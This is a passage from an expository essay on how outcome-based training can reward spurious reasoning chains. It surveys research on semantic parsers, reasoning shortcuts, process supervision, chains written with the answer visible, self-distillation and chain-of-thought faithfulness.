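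The proposed remedy is to measure, during training, how much the hidden variable improves on the original model's predictions, and to concentrate on the tokens that model was most uncertain about, where a choice of strategy is most likely to show. On artificial problems with several known solution methods, the recovered strategies matched the known ones well, and the same value of the variable produced the same strategy on different problems. The researchers could check this because they already knew the strategies, which is seldom true of ordinary questions and answers.

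## Why a correct answer does not fix the steps that led to it

The three-chain calculation showed that learning the answer "England" does not make the valid chain more probable relative to the spurious one. The same problem arises whenever a question has more than one route to its answer. The general argument has three premises:

1. Outcome supervision scores a reasoning chain only by the answer it leads to.
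2. On many sets of training questions, some spurious chains lead to the correct answers as often as valid ones do.
3. Training changes the probability of a chain only in response to its score.

If all three are true, training on answers cannot favor the valid chains over those spurious ones. The outcome depends on which kind the model was more likely to write before training, given only the question.

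Premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 2 is an empirical claim and needs evidence. Premise 3 is an idealization, because luck in sampling also matters and developers can build in other preferences, such as a penalty for length.

The argument is compatible with the assumption Zelikman and colleagues made in STaR, that chains leading to correct answers are better than chains leading to incorrect ones. That may well be true on average, but the argument concerns only the chains that pass their filter, which all lead to correct answers. It also differs from the bad-lot objection, which concerns chains the model never wrote, because the problem would remain even if the model had written every possible chain.

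### Spurious programs

Some of the clearest evidence for premise 2 comes from semantic parsers, which translate a question into a short program that a computer can run on a table or database. The program plays the part of the reasoning chain. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, studied what happens when the training data contain only questions and answers. One of their questions was "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?", about this table of an athlete's results:

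| Year | Place | Venue | Time in seconds | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Second | Hungary | 47.12 | 400 meters |
| 2003 | First | Finland | 46.69 | 400 meters |
| 2005 | Eleventh | Germany | 46.62 | 400 meters |
| 2007 | First | Thailand | 182.05 | Relay |
| 2008 | Seventh | China | 180.32 | Relay |

The question asks where the last first-place finish in a table took place, and the answer is Thailand. A correct program finds the first-place finishes, takes the last one and returns its venue. A spurious program takes the first-place finish with the longest time, which also happened in Thailand. Another subtracts 1 from the year in the last row and looks up the venue for 2007, which is also Thailand.

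Pasupat and Liang developed a search method that finds every program up to a certain size that gives the right answer to a question about a table. Across 14,152 questions, it found an average of about 25,000 programs per question. Many of these do the same calculation in different ways, so Pasupat and Liang ran the programs on 30 altered versions of each table and grouped those that always gave the same results. This left an average of 1,237 groups per question. If a question is unambiguous, at most one group is correct.

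### Reasoning shortcuts

The same problem affects systems that combine a neural network with logic. The network identifies concepts in an image, such as "red light" or "pedestrian", and a fixed rule works out the answer from them. The training data usually contain only images and answers. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) studied *reasoning shortcuts*, in which the network learns the wrong concepts but the answers are still right.

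Suppose a self-driving car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will stop correctly every time. But if engineers reuse the network in an autonomous ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will then ignore pedestrians too.

More data may not help. In one experiment by Marconato and colleagues, the answer was 1 if an odd number of three bits were 1, and 0 otherwise. The system had to pass the bits through an intermediate layer that was supposed to represent them. The training data included all eight combinations of three bits, four for each answer, but the system could still confuse any combination with another that has the same answer. This allows 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 ways to get every answer right, only one of which represents the bits correctly. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system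 until each had produced 30 models with nearly perfect answers. Every model had learned a shortcut, meaning that it reached the right answers while misrepresenting the bits. When they redesigned the systems so they had to interpret each bit separately, no model learned a shortcut.

That change was not enough in a second experiment, where the system had to add two handwritten digits. The training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, such as 4 + 8 and 3 + 9. A network can read every 4 as a 9 and every 8 as a 3, and still get 12 for 4 + 8. One system scored 99.3 out of 100 for its sums and 0.2 for recognizing the digits.

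*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If swapping two concepts leaves every rule satisfied, more examples of the same rules cannot help a model tell the concepts apart.

A language model is less able to redefine its concepts, because it learned what words like "pedestrian" mean from a lot of other text. But it can still combine ordinary concepts into an argument that does not support its conclusion, as in the filming-location chain.

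### Right answers with wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K. One used only final answers, and the other had the model imitate solutions written by people. The two models got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But when the final answer was correct, the first model's reasoning contained a mistake 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the second. The checkers often disagreed about what was a mistake, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If a mistake counts only when both checkers found it, the figures are 7.9% and 4.8%.

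Later studies used harder problems and found flawed reasoning behind a larger share of correct answers. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports how people graded solutions to 146 competition mathematics problems. Of the 117 solutions with a correct final answer, only 49.6% had sound reasoning. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, none of the 13 correct answers had sound reasoning. Models have since become far better at such problems, so these rates do not describe the best current systems.

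*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning chains from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning. The problem was worst on HotpotQA, at 68% on average. A chain counted as flawed if it scored below 0.8 for reasoning quality, so these figures depend on that cutoff.

Counting every faulty step can also exaggerate the problem, because models often try an idea, notice that it fails and start again. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) mapped which steps in a chain depend on which others and found that 79.6% of errors had no connection to the final answer. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer. The remaining 6.0% served as premises for a correct answer, and only these errors make a chain spurious.

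### Steps that are determined but hard to find

Sometimes the answers determine the steps, but a learner still has trouble finding those steps. Suppose each question is a row of 20 bits, and the answer is the parity of the bits in ten particular positions, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The learner knows that ten positions matter but not which ten.

There are 184,756 ways to choose ten positions out of 20. A wrong set of positions gives the right answer to a random question half the time, so each labeled question rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. Since 2¹⁸ is 262,144, about 18 labeled questions provide enough information to choose among all the sets. On average, 0.7 wrong sets would remain after 18 questions, and fewer than 0.01 would remain after 25.

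Finding the right set is difficult for a learner that works by gradual improvement. A guess with nine of the ten positions right matches only half of the answers, the same as a guess with none right. The learner gets no signal that it is getting closer, so it may have to try the sets one at a time. A computer can do this quickly for 20 bits, but there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 positions out of 100, even though about 97 labels would carry enough information to choose among them. Someone who knew that the answer was a parity could avoid the search by solving a system of linear equations, if the labels contained no errors, but ordinary training by trial and error does not do this.

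Suppose the learner also sees a partial result after each of the ten positions, showing whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Each change in the partial result depends on a single position, so the learner has at most 20 options to test at each step, or 200 in total. Eighteen questions are almost always enough to determine every step. The partial results help mainly by dividing one large search into ten small ones.

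Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, calculated how little a right-or-wrong reward helps with a similar problem. In their version, the model does not know how many positions matter. It goes through the bits in order and decides whether to include each one. For each decision, Barzilai and colleagues define a ratio:

ρ = P(right answer | the model makes this choice) / P(right answer | it does not)

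Training makes the choice more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1. If the model begins by choosing at random, then for the correct choice

ρ = 1 + 1/2^(d−1)

where d is the number of bits. With 20 bits, making one correct choice raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to about 50.0001%, because it helps only if the other 19 choices are also correct.

Most reasoning problems are probably easier than this. If each wrong step halves the chance of a right answer, ρ is 2 for every correct step, however long the chain. Barzilai and colleagues proved that the number of training rounds in this case grows roughly with the square of the chain's length, not exponentially. They think real problems usually resemble this case, which is plausible for arithmetic, where one mistake usually makes the result wrong. But relying on the filming location does not reduce the chance of answering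 "England", so the reward still does not discourage it.

### Learning theory with and without the chain

In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) make a more general comparison between learning from answers and learning from whole chains. They assume that the same rule produces each token from the text before it. Applying the rule T times gives a chain of T tokens, and the last token is the answer. The learner has a class of candidate rules and must find one that predicts the answers to new questions. The table shows roughly how many training examples the learner needs, leaving out constants and the dependence on the desired accuracy.

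| What is known about the class of rules | Learning from answers alone | Learning from whole chains |
|---|---|---|
| It contains N rules | log N | log N |
| Its VC dimension is D | D × T | D × log T |

The first row explains the parity example, since log₂ 184,756 is about 17.5. Seeing the steps does not improve this guarantee. The VC dimension in the second row measures how flexible a class is, as the largest number of inputs to which its rules can assign every possible pattern of zeros and ones. If D is 10 and T is 1,000, then for some classes a learner with fewer than 5,000 answers will usually get at least a quarter of new questions wrong. With whole chains, a constant times about 100 examples is enough.

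Joshi and colleagues also compared computing time. If a program can efficiently find a rule that fits single steps, it can also learn efficiently from whole chains. Learning from answers alone may still take impractically long, as in the search for the ten positions.

More recent work has improved the result for whole chains. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that the number of examples need not depend on the length of the chain if the VC dimension is finite. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) and *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) study the harder task of reproducing the entire chain, where a single wrong token counts as failure. They examine how many more examples this takes than learning to predict one token.

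Jia, Rakhlin and Xie showed in a 2025 paper, cited by Barzilai and colleagues, that in some settings learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from steps, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with length.

These results assume that the chains in the training data come from the true rule, but reconstructed chains may not. In the parity problem, someone who knew only the answers could write partial results for the wrong ten positions and change the last result whenever it didn't match the known answer. A learner trained on these chains would be learning from steps, but the theory would not guarantee any of the benefits.

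### Testing a chain on other questions

One reply to the underdetermination argument is that a spurious chain of reasoning may give the right answer to one question but should fail on others. For example, relying on the filming location gives the wrong country for *Blade Runner*. With enough varied questions, premise 2 would no longer hold.

Pasupat and Liang tested this reply with altered tables. In one of them, the last first-place finish is in China and the slowest is in Germany, so the program that looks for the longest time answers Germany instead of China. For each question, they chose the five altered tables that would best separate the groups of programs. With correct answers for all five, they could rule out 98.3% of the spurious programs, but only 32.7% of questions were left with a single group.

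Real answers from crowd workers worked less well, because some were wrong or reflected a different reading of the question. For 11.3% of questions, the workers' answers ruled out every program, including the correct ones. For the rest, they ruled out 92.1% of the spurious programs.

Asking a different kind of question can help more than asking more of the same kind. Marconato and colleagues trained systems on three pairs of handwritten digits. Systems that learned only to add scored almost zero on recognizing the digits, although one got nearly all its sums right. When the systems had to give both the sum and the product, their digit recognition scores rose to between 98 and 100.

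The reply is weaker for language models than for programs. A program applies the same procedure to every table, but a language model writes a new chain for each question. The model could use the birthplace for *Blade Runner* and the filming location for *Alien*, and get both right. Getting one question wrong by using the filming location discourages the model from using it on another only if the model treats the two questions alike.

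### Narrowing the choice with evidence

Supplying evidence can rule out some chains of reasoning that the answer alone would allow. A chain restricted to the three facts supplied about *Alien* cannot mention Shepperton Studios, because the studio is not among them. But people have to enforce this restriction, since the model may already know about the studio. A chain that uses only the supplied evidence can still be spurious, as with the tennis player who shared a film director's name. Supplying the evidence raised the scores of EviPath's agents, but those scores measure only the answers, so they do not show whether the steps improved.

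A reward for using the evidence can distinguish between chains with the same answer. Salimi and colleagues show how a model's response to one question changed during training with CEDAR-GRPO. The answer was correct at all three points they examined, so a reward for correctness alone would have been the same each time. The chain addressed none of the question's three details after 48 training steps, two after 534, and all three after 1,018. This is an improvement, but a chain that mentions every detail may still connect them incorrectly.

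### Relying on a good model

On this argument, whether valid or spurious chains are favored depends on which chains the model tends to produce when given only the question. One could object that if a strong model already tends to produce valid chains, training on answers should do little harm. The argument would then be correct but matter little in practice.

Barzilai and colleagues give a simple example in which everything depends on the starting model. The question is either 1 or 2, and the model must write two digits. Writing "1, 1" is always correct. Writing "2, 2" is correct only when the question is 1, which is half the time. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p at each step. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability p. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Training therefore favors 1 only if

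p > (1 − p)/2

which means that p must be above 1/3. A model that starts above this level learns to answer correctly every time, while one that starts below it ends up always writing "2, 2" and is right only half the time. The starting model can therefore outweigh the reward even when valid chains do earn more.

A correct answer is also less likely to come from good reasoning when the model usually gets the question wrong. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) compared reasoning chains that all ended in correct answers. The reasoning was better on questions that the model had often answered correctly before training. On questions that the model failed to learn, the reasoning in its correct chains did not improve much during training.

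The same kind of reward can have different effects on different tasks. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained models on two problems and checked both each answer and the sequence behind it. On a scheduling problem, the chance of finding the right sequence at least once in 256 attempts rose from 0.14 to about 0.64. The other problem was to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. There, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning, gave only short answers, and remained poor at finding the right sequence.

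Better models produce spurious chains of reasoning less often, but a correct answer still does not show that a particular chain is valid. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked models to write logical proofs that a program could check line by line. On one set of problems, GPT-4.1 succeeded 35% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%, and both are now old models. Even strong models sometimes wrote proofs containing steps that they rejected when asked about them separately.

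### Checking the steps

The argument does not apply to process supervision because premise 1 no longer holds when the score depends on more than the answer. Uesato and colleagues had people mark the first major mistake in each chain. They used these marks to train a reward model, a second language model that estimates whether the steps so far are correct. With this reward model, the share of correct answers with faulty chains fell to 3.8%, compared with 12.4% for the best result from reinforcement learning directly on final answers.

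Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on whether the final answers were right did about as well. The share fell to 3.4% when the model being trained had also learned from human-written solutions, and to 5.5% when it had not. The reward model's judgments agreed more closely with the human marks for each step than with the final outcomes it was trained on. This is probably because a wrong step in a school mathematics problem usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model that learns to predict the outcome also learns to recognize bad steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to other kinds of problem. It should not be expected where invalid reasoning reaches the right answer as often as valid reasoning.

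The main drawback of process supervision is its cost. Uesato and colleagues obtained usable marks for 1,560 chains, covering 9,856 steps, after discarding about 20% of the original data because annotators disagreed too often or the questions were ambiguous. These were school mathematics problems, and the annotators had a correct solution for reference. Checking chains in medicine or law would require experts.

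Marking only some of the steps takes less work but is less reliable. In the digit problem with 16 pairs, the correct labels for 4 and 9 should in principle be enough to identify all the other digits. But when Marconato and colleagues added labels for just those two, none of their three systems scored above 22 for recognizing digits. Two of them reached 88 or more when the researchers also encouraged the network to use all the digits about equally often.

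Language models can do some of the checking. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) added a reward based on another model's judgment of each chain of reasoning, and the chains became clearer and easier to verify. But when *EngTrace* (2025) tested automatic checks on engineering problems for which experts had marked the flawed steps in correct answers, an arithmetic check and a language model's judgments together found only 36% of those steps.

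## What changes when the writer of the chain can see the answer

Even a chain with no faulty steps can be a poor example to learn from. Suppose a key is in one of ten identical boxes. A writer who knows where it is writes, "Open box 7. The key is there." Both the chain and its answer are correct. But if we train a model on thousands of such chains, in which the box number varies and nothing in the question hints at it, the model learns to name a box at random and say the key is there. It is right 10% of the time. A writer who did not know the answer would have opened the boxes in turn, and a model that learned to do the same would always find the key.

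The writer draws chains from an answer-conditioned distribution, but the trained model has to reason from the question alone, so a step may depend on information the model will not have. Most questions contain some clue to the answer, so the damage is seldom as complete as it is with the boxes. The damage is hard to measure because few experiments change only whether the writer can see the answer.

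### A writer that copied the answer

While developing TRICE, Phan and colleagues tried training a separate writer that saw the answer. With careful tuning they could sometimes stop it from producing empty chains, but it then learned a different shortcut. In one problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. The house is then worth $200,000 and has cost him $130,000, so his profit is $70,000. The writer wrongly took the house to be worth 150% of $80,000, or $120,000, and calculated a loss of $10,000, but still gave 70,000 as its final answer. The model that saw only the question made the same mistake in almost the same words, but answered −10,000.

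In one run, seeing the answer changed the writer's final answer and almost nothing else. The KL divergence of the writer from the question-only model was 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for all the text before the final answer and 42.5 nats for the final answer. On average, the writer gave its reasoning about 1.8 times the probability that the question-only model did, and its final answer about 3 × 10¹⁸ times.

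This chain would pass a program that checks only final answers. It would also pass a check on how far the reasoning departs from what the model tends to write when given only the question, because the model would have made the same mistake without seeing the answer.

TRICE normally uses a prompt containing the answer to write its first chain for each question. On GSM8K this slowed training and worsened the results, so Phan and colleagues left the answer out. They suspected that having the answer in the prompt sometimes encourages a model to write untrustworthy explanations.

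### Three measures of dependence on the answer

The answer can also influence a chain from its first step. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this influence in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They took 10,000 requests from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had Qwen3-Max, a strong model, write an answer to each and improve it over several rounds. They then gave a smaller model each request and its answer, and had it write a chain leading from one to the other.

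*Word overlap* is the share of the answer's distinctive words that also appear in the chain:

Σ_w r(w) × min(count of w in z, count of w in y) / Σ_w r(w) × (count of w in y)

The sums cover the words in the answer that do not appear in the question, except common words such as "the". The weight r(w) is larger for rarer words.

*Step-by-step dependence* is how much more certain the model becomes about each next token when it can see the answer. It uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v), which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more possible tokens. For a chain of n tokens, the measure is

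(1/n) Σ_t [H(p(· | x, z₁, …, z_t₋₁)) − H(p(· | x, y, z₁, …, z_t₋₁))]

If four next tokens are equally likely without the answer but only two are equally likely with it, the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1. Peng and colleagues calculated this difference at five points in each chain instead of at every token to save computation.

*Recoverability* is how much easier the chain makes it to predict the answer. Let ℓ be the average log probability of the answer's tokens. The measure is

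[ℓ(y | x, z) − ℓ(y | x)] / −ℓ(y | x)

with negative values counted as zero. If the chain raises ℓ from −2 to −1.5, its recoverability is 25%.

Two of these measures, word overlap and recoverability, would be misleading for a question like the one about *Alien*. A good chain has to mention England and should make "England" almost certain, so it would score close to the maximum on both. The measures make more sense for the long answers used here, where a high score may mean that the chain contains a draft of the answer. Even then, high recoverability is not clearly bad, because Wang and colleagues' perplexity search tried to maximize it and their refined chains produced a better writing model.

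Step-by-step dependence has a different weakness, because it measures changes in how certain the model is about the next token but not in which token it favors. Suppose that without the answer, a model gives a 90% probability to a token that starts a sentence about the filming location and 10% to one that starts a sentence about the director, and that seeing the answer reverses these probabilities. The likely next step has changed, but the entropy is the same. Peng and colleagues therefore also compared the two distributions directly, using KL divergence, and got similar results.

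### Telling a model to hide the answer

An obvious remedy is to tell the writer not to reveal the answer. Peng and colleagues compared chains written without special instructions with chains from two such prompts. One repeatedly forbade any hint of the answer, and the other also threatened that the model would be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler" if it leaked anything. They also tested their own method, in which the model writes an abstract outline before the chain.

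In the table, 0 is the score of chains written from the question alone, and 50 is the median of the four methods on Qwen3-4B. Lower scores mean less dependence on the answer.

| How the model wrote the chain | Word overlap | Step-by-step dependence | Recoverability | Step-by-step dependence on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 49.6 |
| Told to hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
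| Told to hide it, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 50.4 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 43.4 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly lowered word overlap but raised step-by-step dependence from 47.5 to 52.5. On Qwen3-8B, the increase was only about one point. In an earlier version of the research, which used a different measure of the process, the increase mostly disappeared after recalibration. Peng and colleagues dropped that measure because it depended too much on a chain's length and format. The instruction probably does not make the chain independent of the answer, but there is weaker evidence that it makes the dependence worse.

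Peng and colleagues compare the effect to human thought suppression. The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that people who try not to think of a white bear have to keep checking whether they are thinking of one, which keeps the bear in mind. A model that must not reveal an answer might have to keep comparing its words with the answer. Peng and colleagues call this a hypothesis and suggest tests, such as measuring whether the instruction makes the model attend more to the answer while it writes, but they have not run them. A simpler explanation is that a writer who avoids certain words has to choose substitutes, and those choices are easier to predict for anyone who knows which words are off limits.

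Hindsight bias may be a closer human parallel. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those he told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. They were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had affected their judgment. Fischhoff's participants estimated probabilities and did not write out their reasoning, but they also failed to ignore a known answer when asked to.

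### Writing an outline first

Peng and colleagues instead have the model write an outline to follow, then expand it into a full chain. Each line of the outline has one of eight labels, such as "plan", "retrieve", "infer" or "evaluate", and a short description of the step without its result. A line might read "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". For the *Alien* question, the outline might be to retrieve the film's director, retrieve that person's birthplace, and infer which country contains it.

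The outline lowered all three scores. Step-by-step dependence fell from 47.5 to 33.3, or from 31.5 to 22.8 in the original units. Chains written without the answer scored 2.3 in those units, so the outline removed only about 30% of the dependence that came from seeing the answer.

Peng and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an outline can reveal about the answer. Each line's label is one of eight, so it can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the answer. The labels in a ten-line outline can therefore carry at most 30 bits, plus whatever leaks through the descriptions and the number of lines. That is a tight limit for an answer several paragraphs long, but it is more than enough to identify "England", since picking one country out of about 200 takes fewer than 8 bits. The limit also applies only to the outline, and the model can still see the answer when it writes the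 full chain.

Even an outline without results can contain hindsight. The line about which country contains the birthplace does, just as it did in EviPath's plan.

### How the trained models performed

To test whether less dependent chains make better training data, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 100,000 LMArena requests, with chains written in each of these ways. They also trained a version of the chain writer to follow the outline format more reliably. The table shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems.

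| Training chains | Qwen3-8B, GPQA | Qwen3-8B, AIME | Qwen3-32B, GPQA | Qwen3-32B, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.1 | 70.0 | 64.1 | 73.3 |
| No special instruction | 49.5 | 33.3 | 60.6 | 56.7 |
| Told to hide the answer | 51.0 | 35.0 | 60.1 | 52.5 |
| Told to hide it, with a threat | 51.2 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 49.2 |
| Outline first | 53.2 | 40.0 | 62.7 | 56.7 |
| Outline first, with a trained writer | 56.6 | 44.2 | 65.2 | 59.2 |

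Training on ordinary reconstructed chains cut Qwen3-8B's AIME score from 70.0 (21 problems) to 33.3 (10 problems). The best outline method raised the score to 44.2, recovering about 30% of the loss. Peng and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models trained on chains written with the answer in view learn a confident, linear style of reasoning that fails on unfamiliar problems.

But the training data would probably have hurt the model's mathematics whether or not the writer of the chains had seen the answer. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that LMArena requests contain little competition mathematics. The chains were also short, averaging fewer than 400 tokens in the measurements on Qwen3-4B, while a reasoning model may need many thousands for a competition problem. A model that learns to stop after a few hundred tokens will do badly on AIME.

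The necessary control is to fine-tune the same model on chains written from the same requests without seeing the answers, and then test it on AIME. The closest published comparison used 16,000 requests and tested chat quality with ArenaHard. Training on ordinary attempts by Qwen3-Max-Preview gave a score of 45.2, and training on reconstructed chains gave 44.0. With a different model in place of Qwen3-Max-Preview, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. These gaps are far smaller than the fall on AIME, but they may understate the harm because the reconstructed chains presumably came with better answers, which had been through several rounds of improvement.

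The comparisons among reconstructed chains avoid the problem with the data, because every method used similar requests. Writing an outline first gave better results, but only modestly so on mathematics. It raised Qwen3-8B's AIME score from 33.3 to 40.0, a gain of two problems out of 30, and left Qwen3-32B's at 56.7. The trained writer did better, but it had learned from examples based on the stronger Qwen3-Max's reasoning, which may partly explain its advantage. The formulas for that version also give the model being trained the answer, which would defeat the purpose, so they may contain an error.

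On the chat tests, the outline beat ordinary reconstructed chains for all four models that Peng and colleagues trained. On ArenaHard, for example, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 50.8 to 56.3. Telling the writer to hide the answer slightly raised every model's score on ArenaHard but lowered every model's score on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. Step-by-step dependence therefore does not reliably predict how useful a set of chains will be.

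### The same instruction with better results

In RAVR, Lin and colleagues similarly tell the model to write as if discovering the solution in real time, "without mentioning or implying any prior access to the reference answer". Yet RAVR raised accuracy in both mathematics and general reasoning. One possible explanation is that RAVR has a KL penalty for diverging from the question-only distribution, while Peng and colleagues' fine-tuning does not.

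The evidence for this explanation is weak. When Lin and colleagues removed the KL term, performance on mathematics improved slightly. They suggest that the answer adds little there beyond exposing errors and preventing overthinking, so the two kinds of chain are already similar. TRICE's failed writer also shows that reasoning can stay very close to the question-only distribution and still be wrong.

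RAVR's continued practice on questions without their answers seems more important. Lin and colleagues found this practice vital, especially for mathematics. The practice directly penalizes habits that work only when the answer is visible, such as naming a box at random. Peng and colleagues' models had no such practice.

Two other differences favor RAVR. The same model writes the chains and learns from them, so it does not have to adopt another model's shorter style. And Lin and colleagues trained on mathematics and science questions, which resemble their tests much more than LMArena requests resemble AIME. They did not measure step-by-step dependence, so their instruction may have increased it too, without visible harm. Fine-tuning a model on Peng and colleagues' chains while it also practiced on questions without answers would help separate these explanations.

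### Learning from a copy that sees the solution

Another way to reduce the mismatch is to let the model write its own chain from the question and use the answer only to correct it. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, do this with two copies of one model. The *student* sees only the question. The *teacher*, a frozen copy of the original model, also sees a worked solution, z*. They call the method on-policy self-distillation, and it works as follows:

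1. The student writes a chain z from the question alone.
2. At each position in that chain, the program calculates which next token the student would choose and which the teacher would choose. The teacher writes nothing itself.
3. The program adjusts the student so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.

The quantity to minimize is the average over positions t of

KL(p_teacher(· | x, z*, z₁, …, z_t₋₁) ‖ p_student(· | x, z₁, …, z_t₋₁))

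If the student begins its answer about *Alien* by discussing the film studio, the teacher might assign more probability to a sentence that turns to Ridley Scott. The student can learn from that correction even if its chain ends in the wrong answer, which a right-or-wrong reward would not allow. It also trains on the kind of text it will have to continue later. But the corrections still come from a model that has been given the solution, so this removes only part of the mismatch.

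Zhao and colleagues found that the teacher and student often disagreed most on stylistic words rather than mathematical ones. They capped how much each possible token could add to the divergence, because training could otherwise collapse. The table shows average scores on three sets of competition problems.

| Model | No further training | Fine-tuned on worked solutions | GRPO, best score | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best score |
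|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The best scores overstate how well both methods work, because they come from the point in training that did best on the test. At step 100, self-distillation had clearly helped only the smallest model. It took little compute, however, because the student wrote one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens.

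Fine-tuning on the worked solutions made all three models worse. Zhao and colleagues blame the solutions' concise style, which shortened the models' reasoning on the tests. This supports the suspicion that short chains caused part of the drop in AIME scores in Peng and colleagues' experiment.

### What the solution adds

The teacher has another advantage besides seeing the solution. Qwen3 models can either respond directly or write a long passage of reasoning first, which is called thinking mode. Zhao and colleagues got their best results when the teacher was in thinking mode and the student was not. The student might therefore be learning to reason as it already can in thinking mode, and the solution might contribute little.

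*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) tested this by training students with teachers that saw only the problem. After 100 steps, these students did better on five competition tests without thinking mode than students whose teachers also saw the solution. The difference was 15.2 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 8.6 for the 8-billion one and 1.4 for the 1.7-billion one, the last of which could be chance. On the same tests in thinking mode, the differences were small and inconsistent. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that distillation without any solution accounted for much of Qwen3-1.7B's improvement on tests taken in thinking mode.

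Seeing the solution did make the teachers better at solving problems. Qiu and Agarwal picked problems that each model had failed to solve in 12 attempts. Without the solution, the teachers solved 0% to 3% of these in new attempts, and with it they solved 41% to 64%. But about a third of the improved responses closely reproduced the supplied solution, and fewer than half were self-contained.

Giving the teacher the solution did not make it good at finding mistakes. When Qiu and Agarwal showed the teacher partial chains that contained an error, it flagged only 13% to 25.5% of those chains. A teacher that ignores the student's mistake and restarts from the solution can still reach the right answer, but it gives the student little indication of what went wrong. In most settings, the teacher also disagreed with the student about as much on correct chains as on incorrect ones.

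The solution can still help despite these results. When the teacher and student copies are both in thinking mode, they differ only in that the teacher sees the solution, so any change in the student must come from it. Qiu and Agarwal found that in this setting the standard method left the Qwen3 models 1.9 to 3.6 points below where they started, while a variant called Purified OPSD left them 0.7 to 1.9 points above. The variant discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes only from the solution, and keeps the target close to what the original model would predict from the problem alone.

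The standard and purified methods also differ in how they measure divergence, so Qiu and Agarwal repeated the comparison on another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, with the same measure for both. The model scored 55.8 before training, 52.4 after training with the standard teacher and 58.5 after training with the purified one. This is better evidence than RAVR's that staying close to the question-only distribution helps. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that the same model also got worse when its teacher saw only the final answer, and that altering the answers shown to the teacher did not solve the problem.

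One likely cause of the decline is that a teacher given the solution has no need to express uncertainty. Qiu and Agarwal cite Jeonghye Kim and colleagues, who found that giving the teacher more information can suppress expressions of uncertainty, and Simran Kaur and colleagues, who found that such teachers can penalize words that signal reconsideration. A student that learns to drop these words may also stop checking its work. RAVR also made its model use "wait" less and "therefore" more, which Lin and colleagues count as an improvement because accuracy rose as well. Hesitation doesn't help when the model is already right, but the student has to decide when to check its work without being given the answer.

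## Whether a written chain shows how a model reached its answer

In the experiments on reconstructed chains, the writer was given the answer. A model can also settle on an answer from the question alone and then write a chain that leads to it. That chain may mislead an auditor about how the model reached its answer, even if the argument is flawless.

### Faithful and valid chains

A chain is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and valid if its steps support the answer. A chain can have either property without the other. The table lists four ways a model might have reached the answer "England" to the question about *Alien*.

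| What the chain says | Faithful if | Unfaithful if |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: Scott was born in South Shields, which is in England | The model worked out the country from his birthplace | The model copied "England" from a note in the prompt |
| Invalid: the crew filmed *Alien* in England | The model inferred the country from the filming location | The model recalled that Scott is English |

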